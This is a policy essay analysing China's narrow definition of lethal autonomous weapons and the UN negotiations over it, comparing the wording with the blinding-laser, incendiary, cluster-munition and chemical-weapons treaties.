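In September 2026, China raised a more technical objection to a draft of the exclusion, which would have applied only if people had determined both the target and "the moment of engagement". China pointed out that weapons set off by something other than their users have existed since the First World War, and that nobody can know in advance when they will be set off. These weapons would lose the exclusion, so the definition would include "a large number of non-autonomous weapons". Israel objected that the draft added "a new cumulative element to the exclusion". Both objections were logically correct, because adding a condition to the exclusion narrows it and so widens the definition.

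Sari identifies another way the text may cover too much. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have qualified, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the parts operate together and be capable of finding and attacking a target. Read literally, it could include any sensor in a network that might one day send data to an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to review the legality of equipment that isn't a weapon.

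The definition could also cover too little. The GGE joined "identify", "select" and "engage" with "and", so a government might argue that a system falls outside the definition if a person performs just one of the three functions. A bill in the U.S. Congress uses "identify, select, or engage" instead. Sari would prefer to drop "identify" and treat it as part of selecting, so that a token human contribution to one function could not exclude a system.

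How much it matters that a definition covers existing weapons depends on what rules apply to the weapons it covers. If every covered weapon were illegal, navies would have to give up their missile defences and would refuse to sign. If a covered weapon only has to meet rules on testing, supervision and targets, a navy loses little by admitting that its gun is autonomous. The ICRC can call the GGE's wording "workable and principled" partly because the ICRC wants to ban only some of the weapons that wording covers.

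### A shell nobody can recall, a jammed drone and a weapon that learns

Armies can't call back a sensor-fused shell or a bullet after firing it, so if impossibility of termination were enough for a ban, the ban would cover most of what they fire. The condition makes sense only for a weapon that also chooses its own target and has some time in which to do it. But China didn't specify how much time, or who must be able to stop the weapon. Harpy's attack can be terminated, because it ends if the enemy switches off the radar, but Harpy's owner doesn't control that.

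The GGE's December 2025 text is more practical on this point. Under it, states should ensure that people can deactivate a LAWS in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A shell whose charges self-destruct when they find no vehicle would satisfy this. Under China's scheme, it would probably fall into neither class.

A jammed drone raises a different problem, because its pilot loses the ability to stop it mid-flight. China's condition seems to describe the weapon's design, so a drone with a radio would fall outside the ban even if everyone expected the radio to fail.

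Under a functional definition, a drone's classification depends on what it does after it loses the link. If it continues towards the vehicle its pilot chose, a person has selected the target and the drone isn't autonomous. If it has software to look for another target, it can select one, so it counts as a LAWS even on flights where the link holds, unless the exclusion applies. Some governments will resist strict rules on this. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, joined the consensus in 2026 on the understanding that the text doesn't require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

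Weapons that learn in the field are the hardest to classify. SPICE-250 learns, but it does so before the strike. Suppose a drone unit sends its video home every evening, engineers retrain the software overnight, and every drone flies with the new version in the morning. The drones would adapt to the war within a day, but none would learn "autonomously", as China's condition requires, and the engineers would expect the improvement. China's condition would therefore not cover what is probably the most practical way for an army to use machine learning in combat.

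The GGE's text addresses both kinds of learning but includes neither in its definition. States should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". States should also review any modification people make that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. The overnight retraining would fall under this second rule.

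### Whether any future weapon would qualify

It is reasonable to ban a weapon before it exists if somebody might build it. China could defend its definition on that basis, as a ban on future weapons, and in 2022 it did refer to the "developing nature of relevant technologies".

A weapon that met the definition would have to be something like a swarm of armed drones with no radio receiver and no timer, perhaps able to recharge itself, since an empty battery would also end the mission. The drones would attack everyone they met and develop methods their makers didn't expect. No known military programme aims at this. The ICRC is worried about trends towards swarms, AI in targeting, and looser limits on where armies may use autonomous weapons and what they may target. These trends could produce weapons with less human control, but armies still want to choose whom they attack and to be able to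 stop.

The one serious reason to want a weapon that nobody can stop is deterrence. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine" that would automatically destroy the world if an enemy attacked. The threat would be credible because the machine's owner couldn't back down. Kahn described it to show how unattractive the idea was. Even that machine would fall outside China's definition, because it doesn't learn.

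Progress in AI wouldn't add many weapons to the banned class either. Even if every weapon in the table learned in the field, behaved in ways its makers didn't expect, and had no stop command or human operator, only the mine would meet all five conditions. The other seven would still attack some targets and not others, so they wouldn't count as indiscriminate. Engineers are trying to make weapons better at telling targets apart, so progress makes weapons less likely to meet this condition.

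A weapon might still come to meet China's definition by accident. An army could build a drone to attack tanks and let it learn during a campaign, and the drone could come to treat every moving object as a tank and stop responding to commands. China's definition fits this case best, and people are right to fear it. But no government would choose to build such a weapon, so the only way to obey the ban would be to avoid building drones that might turn into one. China's definition leaves those drones legal until they already have.

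## Why China drew the line there

China could have chosen its narrow definition for several reasons. It might have wanted credit for supporting a ban without giving up any weapons, or wanted to protect its army and technology companies from a wider rule. It might also have feared a machine that nobody can stop, or thought that bans work best before anyone has the weapon. These reasons are compatible, and different Chinese officials could have held different ones.

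### Credit at little cost

Kania made the best-known case for this explanation four days after China's ban statement of 13 April 2018. On the day of the statement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms and explore new ways of fighting with them. Kania concluded that China's diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop it from building its own autonomous weapons. She described its position as "strategic ambiguity", meaning that China could appear to support a ban while keeping its options open.

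The Chinese military also already had a broader concept. Its 2011 dictionary of military terms defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A drone could fit that definition even if it had an off switch, spared civilians and did not learn. Kania cautions that the entry was old by 2018 and that the military and the diplomats might hold different views.

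According to Kania, China may have wanted to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, where the public cares more about such weapons. The Chinese military has traditionally treated international law as a way to compete with opponents. It calls this "legal warfare" and aims to restrict an opponent through law without being restricted itself. Here the pressure would have to work through reputation, because a ban this narrow would cover neither Chinese nor American weapons. Kania sees a precedent in cyber security, where China repeatedly denounced American "cyber hegemonism" while developing its own offensive capabilities.

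*China and the “Definition Gap”*, from the French international relations institute Ifri, describes a wider pattern in which China signs joint statements but understands their words differently from its partners, and so can change a debate "without changing a single term". The Geneva case fits this pattern only partly, because China published its five conditions and told campaigners that it wanted to ban use only. If it had wanted to mislead people, it could have left its terms vague. But China may still have benefited because headlines had room for "China supports a ban" but not for the five conditions.

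The swarm contest shows that the air force was interested in autonomous swarms, but not that anyone coordinated the two announcements. The contest was also consistent with what the delegation had proposed, since a ban on use doesn't forbid development. Kania had no doubt that China's position was ambiguous, but she was tentative about the purpose, writing that China "might be" ambiguous about the law to leave itself more room to develop such weapons. She also cited research by the political scientist Iain Johnston showing that China has sometimes accepted arms control treaties that constrained it.

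### Fear of a weapon that escapes its owner

The five conditions make more sense as a description of a weapon people fear than as a legal test. The weapon kills indiscriminately, nobody can stop it, and it keeps acquiring abilities its makers never planned. A delegate who understands "killer robot" this way wouldn't think the definition narrow, because it describes exactly what they fear. They might consider a drone with an off switch a different subject.

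The Chinese government has particular reasons for this fear. The army is the armed wing of the Communist Party, and its duties include keeping the Party in power. Kania mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after it answered "No" when asked if it loved the Party. An unpredictable weapon would give the government much more reason to worry. In its 2018 paper, China also expressed concern about killing caused by "breakaway from human control".

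Chinese experts' general understanding of AI may have pushed the definition in the same direction. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) describes intelligent machines as ones that may try to "mimic, augment, or displace human intelligence". Someone who starts from that idea will probably picture an autonomous weapon as a machine that learns, rather than as a sea mine or a Harpy. But the association was defining AI in general, so this is only weak evidence of how Chinese experts would define a weapon.

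Qiao-Franco and Bode have studied the Chinese position most directly. They examine what Chinese actors do in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy, and find that these competing practices shape China's position and pull it in different directions. This is why China can repeatedly support a ban while promoting a narrow understanding of what the ban would cover. On their account, the narrow understanding also separates LAWS from the uses of AI that China considers "beneficial". An official could therefore sincerely condemn LAWS, narrowly defined, and also find it useful that the condemnation doesn't extend to other military AI.

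The main problem with this explanation is that a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, as China told Canada in July 2022. If a weapon that nobody can stop is frightening, it is still frightening when it doesn't learn. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, which is a good reason to require autonomy as well as impossibility of termination, but not to require that the weapon also kill indiscriminately and evolve.

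### Protecting defence and technology

The reasons that require the least guesswork are the ones China gave in WP.6. One is that the technology is "dual-use", meaning the same software and sensors serve both civilian and military purposes. Another is partly about negotiation. China argued that as the discussion becomes broader, "more concerns and divergencies will appear", and states will find it harder to reach any outcome.

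The other reason is defence. China pointed out that a weapon can be autonomous at one link of the killing chain, such as observation, without having indiscriminate effects. Its example was reconnaissance drones, whose autonomy it considers harmless because they don't use it to kill. In its view, a general prohibition might therefore weaken countries' defences and even "their rights to use relevant technologies peacefully".

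China has also raised peaceful use elsewhere. Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told the General Assembly's First Committee in October 2026 that using science and technology peacefully is "an inalienable right of all countries", according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). China was about to submit its own resolution on the subject again. China would also find it unusually hard to confine a rule to the military, because its policy of "civil-military fusion" mixes the civilian and military sectors.

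Rivalry with the United States makes caution more attractive, because a country that believes it is behind has a reason to avoid rules that would keep it behind. *The US factor in Chinese perceptions of militarized AI*, a study of Chinese-language scholarship, finds that Chinese strategists use the United States as a benchmark and role model, and that American success in AI is a primary source of their anxiety. Professor Jinghan Zeng told a UK Parliament committee that China is a major player in autonomous weapons but still some way behind the United States.

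These reasons justify a narrow ban, but not one as narrow as China's. Drafters could protect reconnaissance drones by covering only systems that attack. They could protect a warship's defensive gun by banning autonomous attacks on people and permitting attacks on missiles. Neither exception requires limiting the ban to weapons that cannot be switched off. China's concern about civilian technology likewise supports a functional definition, which can regulate what a finished weapon does without restricting its components.

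### Banning weapons before anyone has them

China may also believe that the best time to ban a weapon is before it exists. In its 2016 position paper, China observed that most states denied that LAWS existed, but it still supported a protocol like the one on blinding lasers. An army will resist losing a weapon it depends on, but no country has to give up an existing weapon if the ban comes first. An early ban would also deny the leading country its head start.

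China has taken a similar approach to outer space. In 2008, China and Russia introduced a draft treaty against placing weapons there. In 2025, according to the United Nations voting record, China supported a First Committee resolution against being the first to place weapons in space and co-sponsored another on preventing an arms race there.

But the draft space treaty would not stop a country from building ground-launched missiles that can hit satellites, and China destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in 2007. Here too, China wanted a text that would ban weapons it had not deployed and let it keep a related one it already had. China may prefer to ban weapons early, or it may favor bans that don't require it to give anything up. These motives are hard to tell apart because a government that prefers early bans will also prefer bans that let it keep what it has.

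### What China has done since

Each explanation predicts something different about how China should behave.

| If China's main reason was | China should |
|---|---|
| Credit at little cost | Vote for popular resolutions that bind nobody, and publicise its support for a ban |
| Fear of losing control | Accept a ban on autonomous weapons that nobody can stop, even if they lack the other features |
| Protecting defence and technology | Resist broad rules, prefer national regulation, and delay binding talks until states agree on their scope |
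| A preference for early bans | Press for a treaty quickly, before armies come to depend on the weapons |

The First Committee has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. These resolutions ban nothing, so voting for them is an easy way for any government to show concern. The 2023 text mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and write a report. It passed by 164 votes to 5, with eight abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). China abstained, although it had proposed a ban and even the United States, which opposed one, voted in favor.

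The 2025 resolution should have been even easier for China to support. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls it "a modest approach". The resolution asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation", and noted the Secretary-General's call for a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. China considers the CCW the right forum and had itself proposed two tiers, but it abstained in the committee. It abstained again when the full Assembly adopted the text by 164 votes to 6, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

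The committee also voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the 2025 text. According to the official United Nations record, China abstained on at least six of them, all in the preamble. The United States voted for all six before opposing the resolution as a whole, and four of the six drew no votes against. China therefore appears to have abstained to distance itself from the whole resolution more than to object to a single sentence.

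The other two years are less informative. The 2024 resolution passed by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), but these totals don't show how China voted. In October 2026, China was not among the five countries that voted against the resolution, so it voted in favor, abstained or didn't vote.

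China's abstentions in 2023 and 2025 are evidence against the simplest version of the theory that it wants credit, because a government looking for easy praise would have voted yes both times. They fit Kania's idea of ambiguity better, since an abstention commits a country to nothing and offends few people. The abstentions are also consistent with caution about scope. Iran, which also abstained in 2023, complained that the resolution didn't clearly define the weapons, and China has been asking for a clear definition since 2016.

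China has been more relaxed about texts on military AI in general. In December 2025, the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain. Five countries voted against it and five abstained, but China did neither. Another resolution demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against it, but China did not. This is some evidence that China's concern about human control is real, but it isn't strong, because 44 countries abstained and China may have been one of them.

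China's speeches fit the cautious explanation best. In a 2024 statement, quoted in Mako's Lieber Institute analysis, China supported a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe". In October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons but repeated that negotiations should wait until conditions were "mature". A year later, Sun listed four principles for military AI, none of which is a prohibition: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation.

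This patience is hard to reconcile with a preference for early bans. The advantage of an early ban is that states agree on it before anyone has the weapon, and every year of waiting makes that less likely. China was more willing to negotiate in 2018, when fewer countries had the relevant technology, than it has been since.

In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining LAWS, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. China could have blocked the text but did not. China wanted two things settled before any negotiation, and states have now largely agreed on the first, how to characterise the weapons. If China still says that conditions aren't mature, it will have to point to the second, the scope of regulation, which its five conditions would keep narrow.

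China's weapons programmes are weak evidence of its motives. Mako writes that China's definition leaves out many autonomous capabilities that the country is developing, and he calls its position "an undeniably comfortable one with little risk". Zeng, however, writes that most Chinese systems are probably not fully autonomous and still have "a heavy element of human control". All four explanations predict that China would build such weapons, because each is compatible with wanting drones that obey orders. Only unusual evidence would help distinguish between the explanations, such as China trying to build a weapon that nobody can stop, or cancelling a useful weapon because it came too close to the definition.

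China's conduct as a whole best fits a government that wants to protect its freedom to develop weapons and technology and sees little reason to hurry. Fear of losing control probably helped determine which weapon China chose to condemn. The desire for credit may explain the 2018 announcement better than it explains anything China has done since.

### Britain, France and Russia set high thresholds too

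Some governments without traditions of legal warfare or Party control have written similar definitions, and China wasn't the first to write one, so those traditions probably don't fully explain China's definition.

British military doctrine published in 2011 and 2017 described an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". To qualify, a machine had to understand what its commander was trying to achieve and choose its own way of achieving it. Harpy doesn't come close to this. Britain could therefore say that it had no autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop any, while continuing to automate the weapons it had.

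In 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI criticised the British definition as "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments and asked for a new one, but the Ministry of Defence declined to change it. By 2022, British policy had shifted towards the human role, and the government opposed weapons that would operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". That standard is better because it no longer depends on how intelligent the machine is, though someone still has to decide how much involvement a given context requires.

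France set a different threshold. In a 2016 paper for the Geneva talks, it characterised LAWS as weapons with no human supervision and no link to the military chain of command. This is close to China's condition on termination, because no army would want to lose contact with its own weapon. France has since accepted the idea of regulating less autonomous weapons as well, but the European proposal it joined in 2022 would still prohibit only weapons "completely" outside human control.

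Russia also wanted the talks to concentrate on future weapons, and its 2018 paper treated LAWS as prospective systems. It opposed any new treaty as well. Explaining its vote against the 2023 resolution, Russia said that these weapons can be more effective than a human operator and reduce errors, and that existing law needs no adaptation. It rejected both a binding instrument and a moratorium. In November 2026, Russian and American opposition watered down the final agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

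Britain and France have moved further on definitions than on obligations. A definition is easy to accept as long as no rule is attached to it. None of these governments blocked the definition of September 2026, which doesn't require a weapon to understand intent or to lose contact with its commanders. But two months later, Britain and France also resisted being bound by new law, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations* (2026), a summary of a report in the Guardian.

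Given this comparison, there is less need for an explanation specific to China. Military powers with very different political systems have all described autonomous weapons in ways that excluded their own, probably because their armed forces wanted to keep what they had. China was unusual in attaching its high threshold to a call for a ban. Britain used its definition to say that it had no such weapons and needed no new law, while China used its own to support a new law that would have changed just as little.

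### Why a drafter need not settle the motive

Officials rarely publish their private reasons, and those reasons can differ within a large government. On Qiao-Franco and Bode's account, a diplomat could want a treaty, an engineer could worry about export rules and an air force officer could want swarms, while the country presents one position. Even a leaked memo would show only what its author thought. China's abstentions make some motives more likely than others, but conduct probably can't identify a single motive.

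The effect of a definition doesn't depend on why someone wrote it. If China's text became law, the same weapons would be legal whether China wrote it out of cynicism or fear. Drafters would also fix it the same way, by removing conditions or requiring fewer of them for a ban. Accusing China of bad faith would make that harder, because its delegates would then have to defend their honesty as well as their wording.

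Motive matters more to a negotiator, who has to guess which changes China might accept, but offering an amendment is more useful than speculating. A delegate could propose banning any autonomous weapon that searches for people to attack and that nobody can stop, whether or not it learns, and state that the ban doesn't cover civilian technology, reconnaissance drones or missile defences. This would address every reason China gave in WP.6 and still prohibit something China says it fears. If China accepted, its motive in 2022 would hardly matter. If it refused, it would have to give a new reason, which the other delegates could judge on its merits.

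## How definitions decided the reach of earlier weapons bans

Governments faced similar problems in 1995, when they negotiated the blinding-laser protocol that China cites as its model. Lasers had many lawful uses, no army had fielded blinding lasers in any number, and the countries developing them didn't want a broad rule. The protocol is narrow, but its wording works very differently from China's five conditions.

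### The wording of the laser ban

Modern armies already relied on lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and these lasers can also burn a retina. A ban on every laser capable of blinding someone would have covered this equipment. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* records that Japan, Italy and the European Union all asked for a text that would exempt such lasers.

*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an account of the talks by an ICRC lawyer who took part. The ICRC wanted to prohibit blinding by any device as a method of warfare, but several governments would accept only a text about lasers. The United States opposed any protocol until 1 September 1995, when Defense Secretary William Perry announced a new policy against lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision". Most of that phrase went into the protocol.

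Delegates couldn't agree on what "specifically" meant. The Americans said the word would cover a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions. The French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British would have preferred "primarily". The ICRC objected that a prohibition shouldn't depend on an ambiguous word and urged the delegates to write the American meaning into the text. They did, so Article 1 bans the use of lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

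The words "as one of their combat functions" extend the ban to blinding lasers that also have other uses. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines, advertising it as a way to injure enemy soldiers' eyes and to damage electronic sensors. If the protocol had covered only lasers whose *sole* function was blinding, the second use would have kept the device legal. Under the adopted wording, the first use is enough to ban it.

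The protocol applies only to permanent blindness, which Article 4 defines as irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision. Loss of vision counts as seriously disabling if visual acuity is below 20/200, measured using both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what a normally sighted person sees at 200. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have required an even greater loss of sight.

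Professor Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries, told delegates that neither figure suited the weapon. Acuity measures blur, which is a good way to assess cataracts, but a laser destroys parts of the retina. Marshall recommended describing the disability instead. Some delegations insisted on a number to establish whether someone had broken the rule, and the drafters kept both the number and a description. Because the test uses both eyes, a soldier blinded in one eye by a laser who kept good sight in the other would not count as permanently blind under the protocol.

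Article 3, the weakest part of the text, excludes blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. A laser aimed at binoculars doesn't damage them but passes through them into the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could reasonably call that incidental. The ban on weapons designed to blind doesn't clearly cover this case either, because it protects "unenhanced" vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses.

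The protocol also does not ban production. Ten states wanted a production ban, but four objected that it would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The protocol therefore prohibits using or transferring blinding lasers. China's 2018 proposal to ban only use followed this model fairly closely, except that it did not cover transfer.

On at least one point, China wanted the laser text to be stricter. Germany had suggested prohibiting commanders from *ordering* the use of lasers to blind people. China opposed this as too lenient, since a soldier might blind someone on his own initiative.

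### Whether the laser ban was hollow

There was good reason to suspect that it would be. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published just before the final negotiations, identified at least five American laser weapons already in prototype. One was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted laser. The US Army said it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet, but classed it as a weapon against optical and electronic sensors. On 31 August, the day before Perry's announcement, the Army had awarded a $16.8 million contract for LCMS units, and it hoped eventually to buy about 2,500. Human Rights Watch thought the Pentagon had worded its new policy so that every existing programme could continue.

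The Pentagon then ordered the Army to stop the LCMS on 5 October 1995, eight days before states adopted the protocol, saying the weapon did not fit with the rule against lasers intended to blind. The United States gave up a weapon it could probably have defended under the wording it had written itself. Norinco also appears to have withdrawn its device from sale. Doswald-Beck remarked at the time that states were following the general intent of the protocol rather than its exact words.

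Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, writes that no state has used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict and no party has violated the protocol banning them. She attributes this partly to the protocol's clear and narrow text, which let states know exactly what they were giving up. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, studied past attempts to control weapons and likewise found that simple agreements with a clear line work better.

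But the definition wasn't the only reason the ban succeeded. Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to restrict it, and blinding lasers had little military value. Human Rights Watch had concluded from interviews with people in the American programmes that the lasers would contribute only marginally to a large battle. Armies could also use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily and remain legal. Crootof therefore doubts that the protocol is a useful precedent for autonomous weapons, many of which can do things that no other weapon can.

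Some laser weapons also survived. In December 2015 the Chinese military's newspaper announced that soldiers had laser guns. These were ostensibly for disabling the optics of drones and armoured vehicles, according to Popular Science's *Chinese Soldiers Have Laser Guns*. A list published by RSIS (2018), a school of international studies in Singapore, includes two Chinese models whose names contain the words "blinding laser weapon". A name doesn't prove that a weapon can permanently blind the naked eye, or that its makers intended it to. If they did intend that, using it would violate a protocol that China has joined, but a weapon designed to dazzle people or destroy sensors is lawful. Outsiders can't easily tell what a weapon was designed to do, which is a lasting problem with any definition based on design.

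Even so, the ban covered a product that a company was advertising and helped to stop another that was close to full production. It is narrow because it concerns one kind of injury, but that one feature is enough to make a weapon illegal. If the drafters had written it the way China wrote its 2022 proposal, they would have banned only lasers that blind people permanently and also work without human control, cannot be switched off, blind everyone regardless of who they are, and learn. Under that wording, Norinco could have kept selling its laser, because a soldier had to pull the trigger.

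### Incendiary weapons and white phosphorus

The CCW's third protocol, from 1980, shows how the word "primarily" can narrow a treaty's reach. It defines an incendiary weapon as one "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury" to people. It excludes munitions whose incendiary effects are incidental, such as flares, tracers and smoke shells.

White phosphorus ignites when it meets air and gives off thick white smoke. Armies fire it to hide their troops and mark targets. Whatever its makers intended, it also sets buildings alight and burns deep into flesh, sometimes flaring up again when a doctor removes the dressing. Human Rights Watch's *Myths and Realities About Incendiary Weapons* (2018) explains that white phosphorus shells fall outside the definition because their makers can say they designed them mainly to produce smoke.

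In November 2004, during the battle for the Iraqi city of Fallujah, American artillery crews fired white phosphorus at insurgents in trenches to drive them into the open, where high explosives could kill them. The United States was not yet bound by the protocol on incendiary weapons. Even if it had been, the protocol's definition would probably have excluded the shells, because it depends on what a weapon was designed to do, regardless of how gunners use it. A wider definition would not have protected the insurgents, though, because the protocol's limits are meant to protect civilians and don't ban the use of incendiary weapons against enemy soldiers.

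Another gap in those limits is that they are weaker for weapons fired from the ground. A state may not use air-dropped incendiary weapons against a military target among a concentration of civilians. It may use ground-launched ones if the target is clearly separated from the civilians and it has taken feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Assessing the Problem* (2021) calls this distinction arbitrary, and it is hard to see why civilians should have less protection from an incendiary shell than from an incendiary bomb.

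The drafters had a reason to include "primarily", since many ordinary munitions start fires and smoke screens save soldiers' lives. Human Rights Watch (2011) proposed amending the protocol to cover all munitions that produce incendiary effects. That wording would cover white phosphorus, but read literally, it could also cover a standard high-explosive bomb that sets a fuel tank alight. Drafters would need to add a threshold, perhaps based on how much of a munition's harm comes from burning.

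Copying the laser protocol's wording wouldn't fully solve the problem. The phrase "one of their combat functions" would cover a shell designed for both smoke and burning, but not one whose makers claimed they had designed it only for smoke. Any test based on design gives manufacturers some control over the legal status of what they sell. The word "primarily" gives them the most, because they can admit that a weapon burns people and still say that burning was not its main purpose.

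Many attempts to correct this weakness have failed. The ICRC asked the CCW's members in 2016 to work on weapons with incendiary effects, and eight years later a roundtable reported by Norwegian People's Aid (2024) was still discussing the inadequacy of the definition. Under the consensus rule, a state that benefits from the old wording can block any change to it. Negotiators of the 1997 landmine treaty, working outside the CCW, avoided the same problem by leaving "primarily" out of their definition.

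### Cluster munitions: five conditions for escaping the ban

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Those that fail to explode can kill farmers and children years later. In Oslo in 2007, a group of states committed to banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". That wording could have led to a treaty much like China's proposal, with a short list of unacceptable weapons and a much longer list of acceptable ones.

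The treaty they adopted in Dublin the following year took another course. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) keeps the Oslo phrase in its preamble but not in its definition. Article 2 covers any conventional munition that disperses explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, and then lists exceptions. The important one is Article 2(2)(c), which exempts a munition only if it has "all of the following characteristics":

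- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out and leaves it inoperable.

The exemption in the Convention on Cluster Munitions has five conditions, as does China's definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons. Meeting all five exempts a munition from the convention's ban, but places a weapon under China's. A munition that meets only four is still illegal under the convention, as the Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* points out. Five yes-or-no conditions have 32 possible sets of answers, of which the convention bans 31 and China's definition bans one.

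So cumulative conditions can weaken or strengthen a treaty, depending on where drafters put them. Each condition added to a ban gives weapons another way to escape it, whereas each condition added to an exception makes the exception harder to qualify for. A delegate who wants a strong treaty should ask for "any" in the prohibition and "all" in the exemption, and should look carefully at any text that reverses them.

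The exemption protects real weapons. The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS are sensor-fused artillery shells of the kind in the earlier coverage test. Each releases two heavy submunitions that search for a vehicle, so both shells meet the conditions. The American CBU-105 bomb also searches for vehicles, but it fails them because it carries forty warheads that weigh less than four kilograms each. Germany, France and Sweden all took part in the Dublin negotiations, and the exemption is unlikely to have matched their shells by chance.

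European governments also wrote a ban around their own arsenals, as China could fairly point out, but they had to give up more than China would under its definition. The conditions are closely related to the harm the treaty was meant to prevent, since two large submunitions leave far fewer unexploded remnants than several hundred small ones. Inspectors can also check most of the conditions by counting the submunitions, weighing one and taking it apart. They could not check in the same way whether a weapon had learned "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

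The drafters also anticipated evasion. Article 1(2) applies the same prohibitions to bomblets specifically designed for release from dispensers that stay attached to an aircraft. Without it, a lawyer might argue that the dispenser is part of the aircraft and that nobody has dropped a cluster munition. States may keep some cluster munitions for training in clearance, but no more than the minimum "absolutely necessary", and they must report on them every year.

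The convention defined cluster munitions widely, but the largest military powers, China, Russia and the United States, did not join it. They did take part in talks on a separate text in the CCW, which failed to reach agreement in 2008. According to the Lieber Institute's *Cluster Munitions and the Ukraine War*, no treaty or customary rule prohibited Russia from using cluster munitions as such in Ukraine, although the general rules against indiscriminate attacks still applied. In July 2023 the United States announced that it would send its own cluster munitions to Ukraine. *The moral and legal case against cluster bombs* (Dunworth, 2023) called that decision "egregious", but it broke no treaty that the United States had joined.

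### Chemical weapons: banning everything except permitted purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, adopted in 1992 and opened for signature in 1993, uses a general purpose criterion, a rule that covers everything in a category except what someone holds for a permitted purpose. Its negotiators needed more than a list of banned substances because chemists can invent new poisons faster than diplomats can list them, and many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses.

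Article II of the convention counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only as long as the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on poisoning people.

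Chlorine, for example, damages the lungs and can kill, so it is toxic and starts out inside the definition. Suppose a town uses one tonne a month to disinfect its drinking water and keeps three tonnes in store. The purpose is peaceful and the amount makes sense for it, so the chlorine is legal. Then an air force fits one of the town's cylinders with a fuse so that it can be dropped from a helicopter. The same chlorine no longer has a permitted purpose, and the cylinder is a chemical weapon before anyone drops it. Quantity matters too. If the town had bought 300 tonnes, inspectors would have reason to ask what the rest was for.

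Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on the town of Saraqib in February 2018. Chlorine isn't on any of the convention's schedules, which list chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Chlorine used this way is still a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, because the schedules determine only how closely inspectors watch a chemical.

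The criterion also covers chemicals the drafters had never heard of. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-designed nerve agents that the schedules did not yet include. States added Novichoks to the schedules the next year, but the substance already counted as a chemical weapon under the criterion.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats white phosphorus more sensibly than the incendiary protocol does, at least in one respect, because its rules depend on the purpose of whoever has the weapon and not only on the manufacturer's. An army may fire white phosphorus for smoke, since that use doesn't rely on its toxicity. If the army used the fumes to poison people, the same shell would become a chemical weapon. The convention doesn't regulate burning, however, so the main complaint about white phosphorus remains. Ibbotson and Shang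 (2025), who examine it under this convention and several others, argue for classifying it as an inhumane weapon of war.

A rule based on purpose can be weakened through its list of permitted purposes. "Law enforcement" has caused the most trouble. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful anaesthetics into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. Some governments thought the law-enforcement exception allowed this kind of operation. In 2021 the convention's members voted that the exception did not cover the use of such chemicals in aerosol form. They could settle the question this way because the convention, unlike the CCW, allows some decisions without consensus.

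Under the criterion, any toxic chemical, even a new one, is covered unless whoever has it has a permitted reason. China's scheme reverses the burden, since a new weapon is outside the ban unless someone can show that it has all five characteristics.

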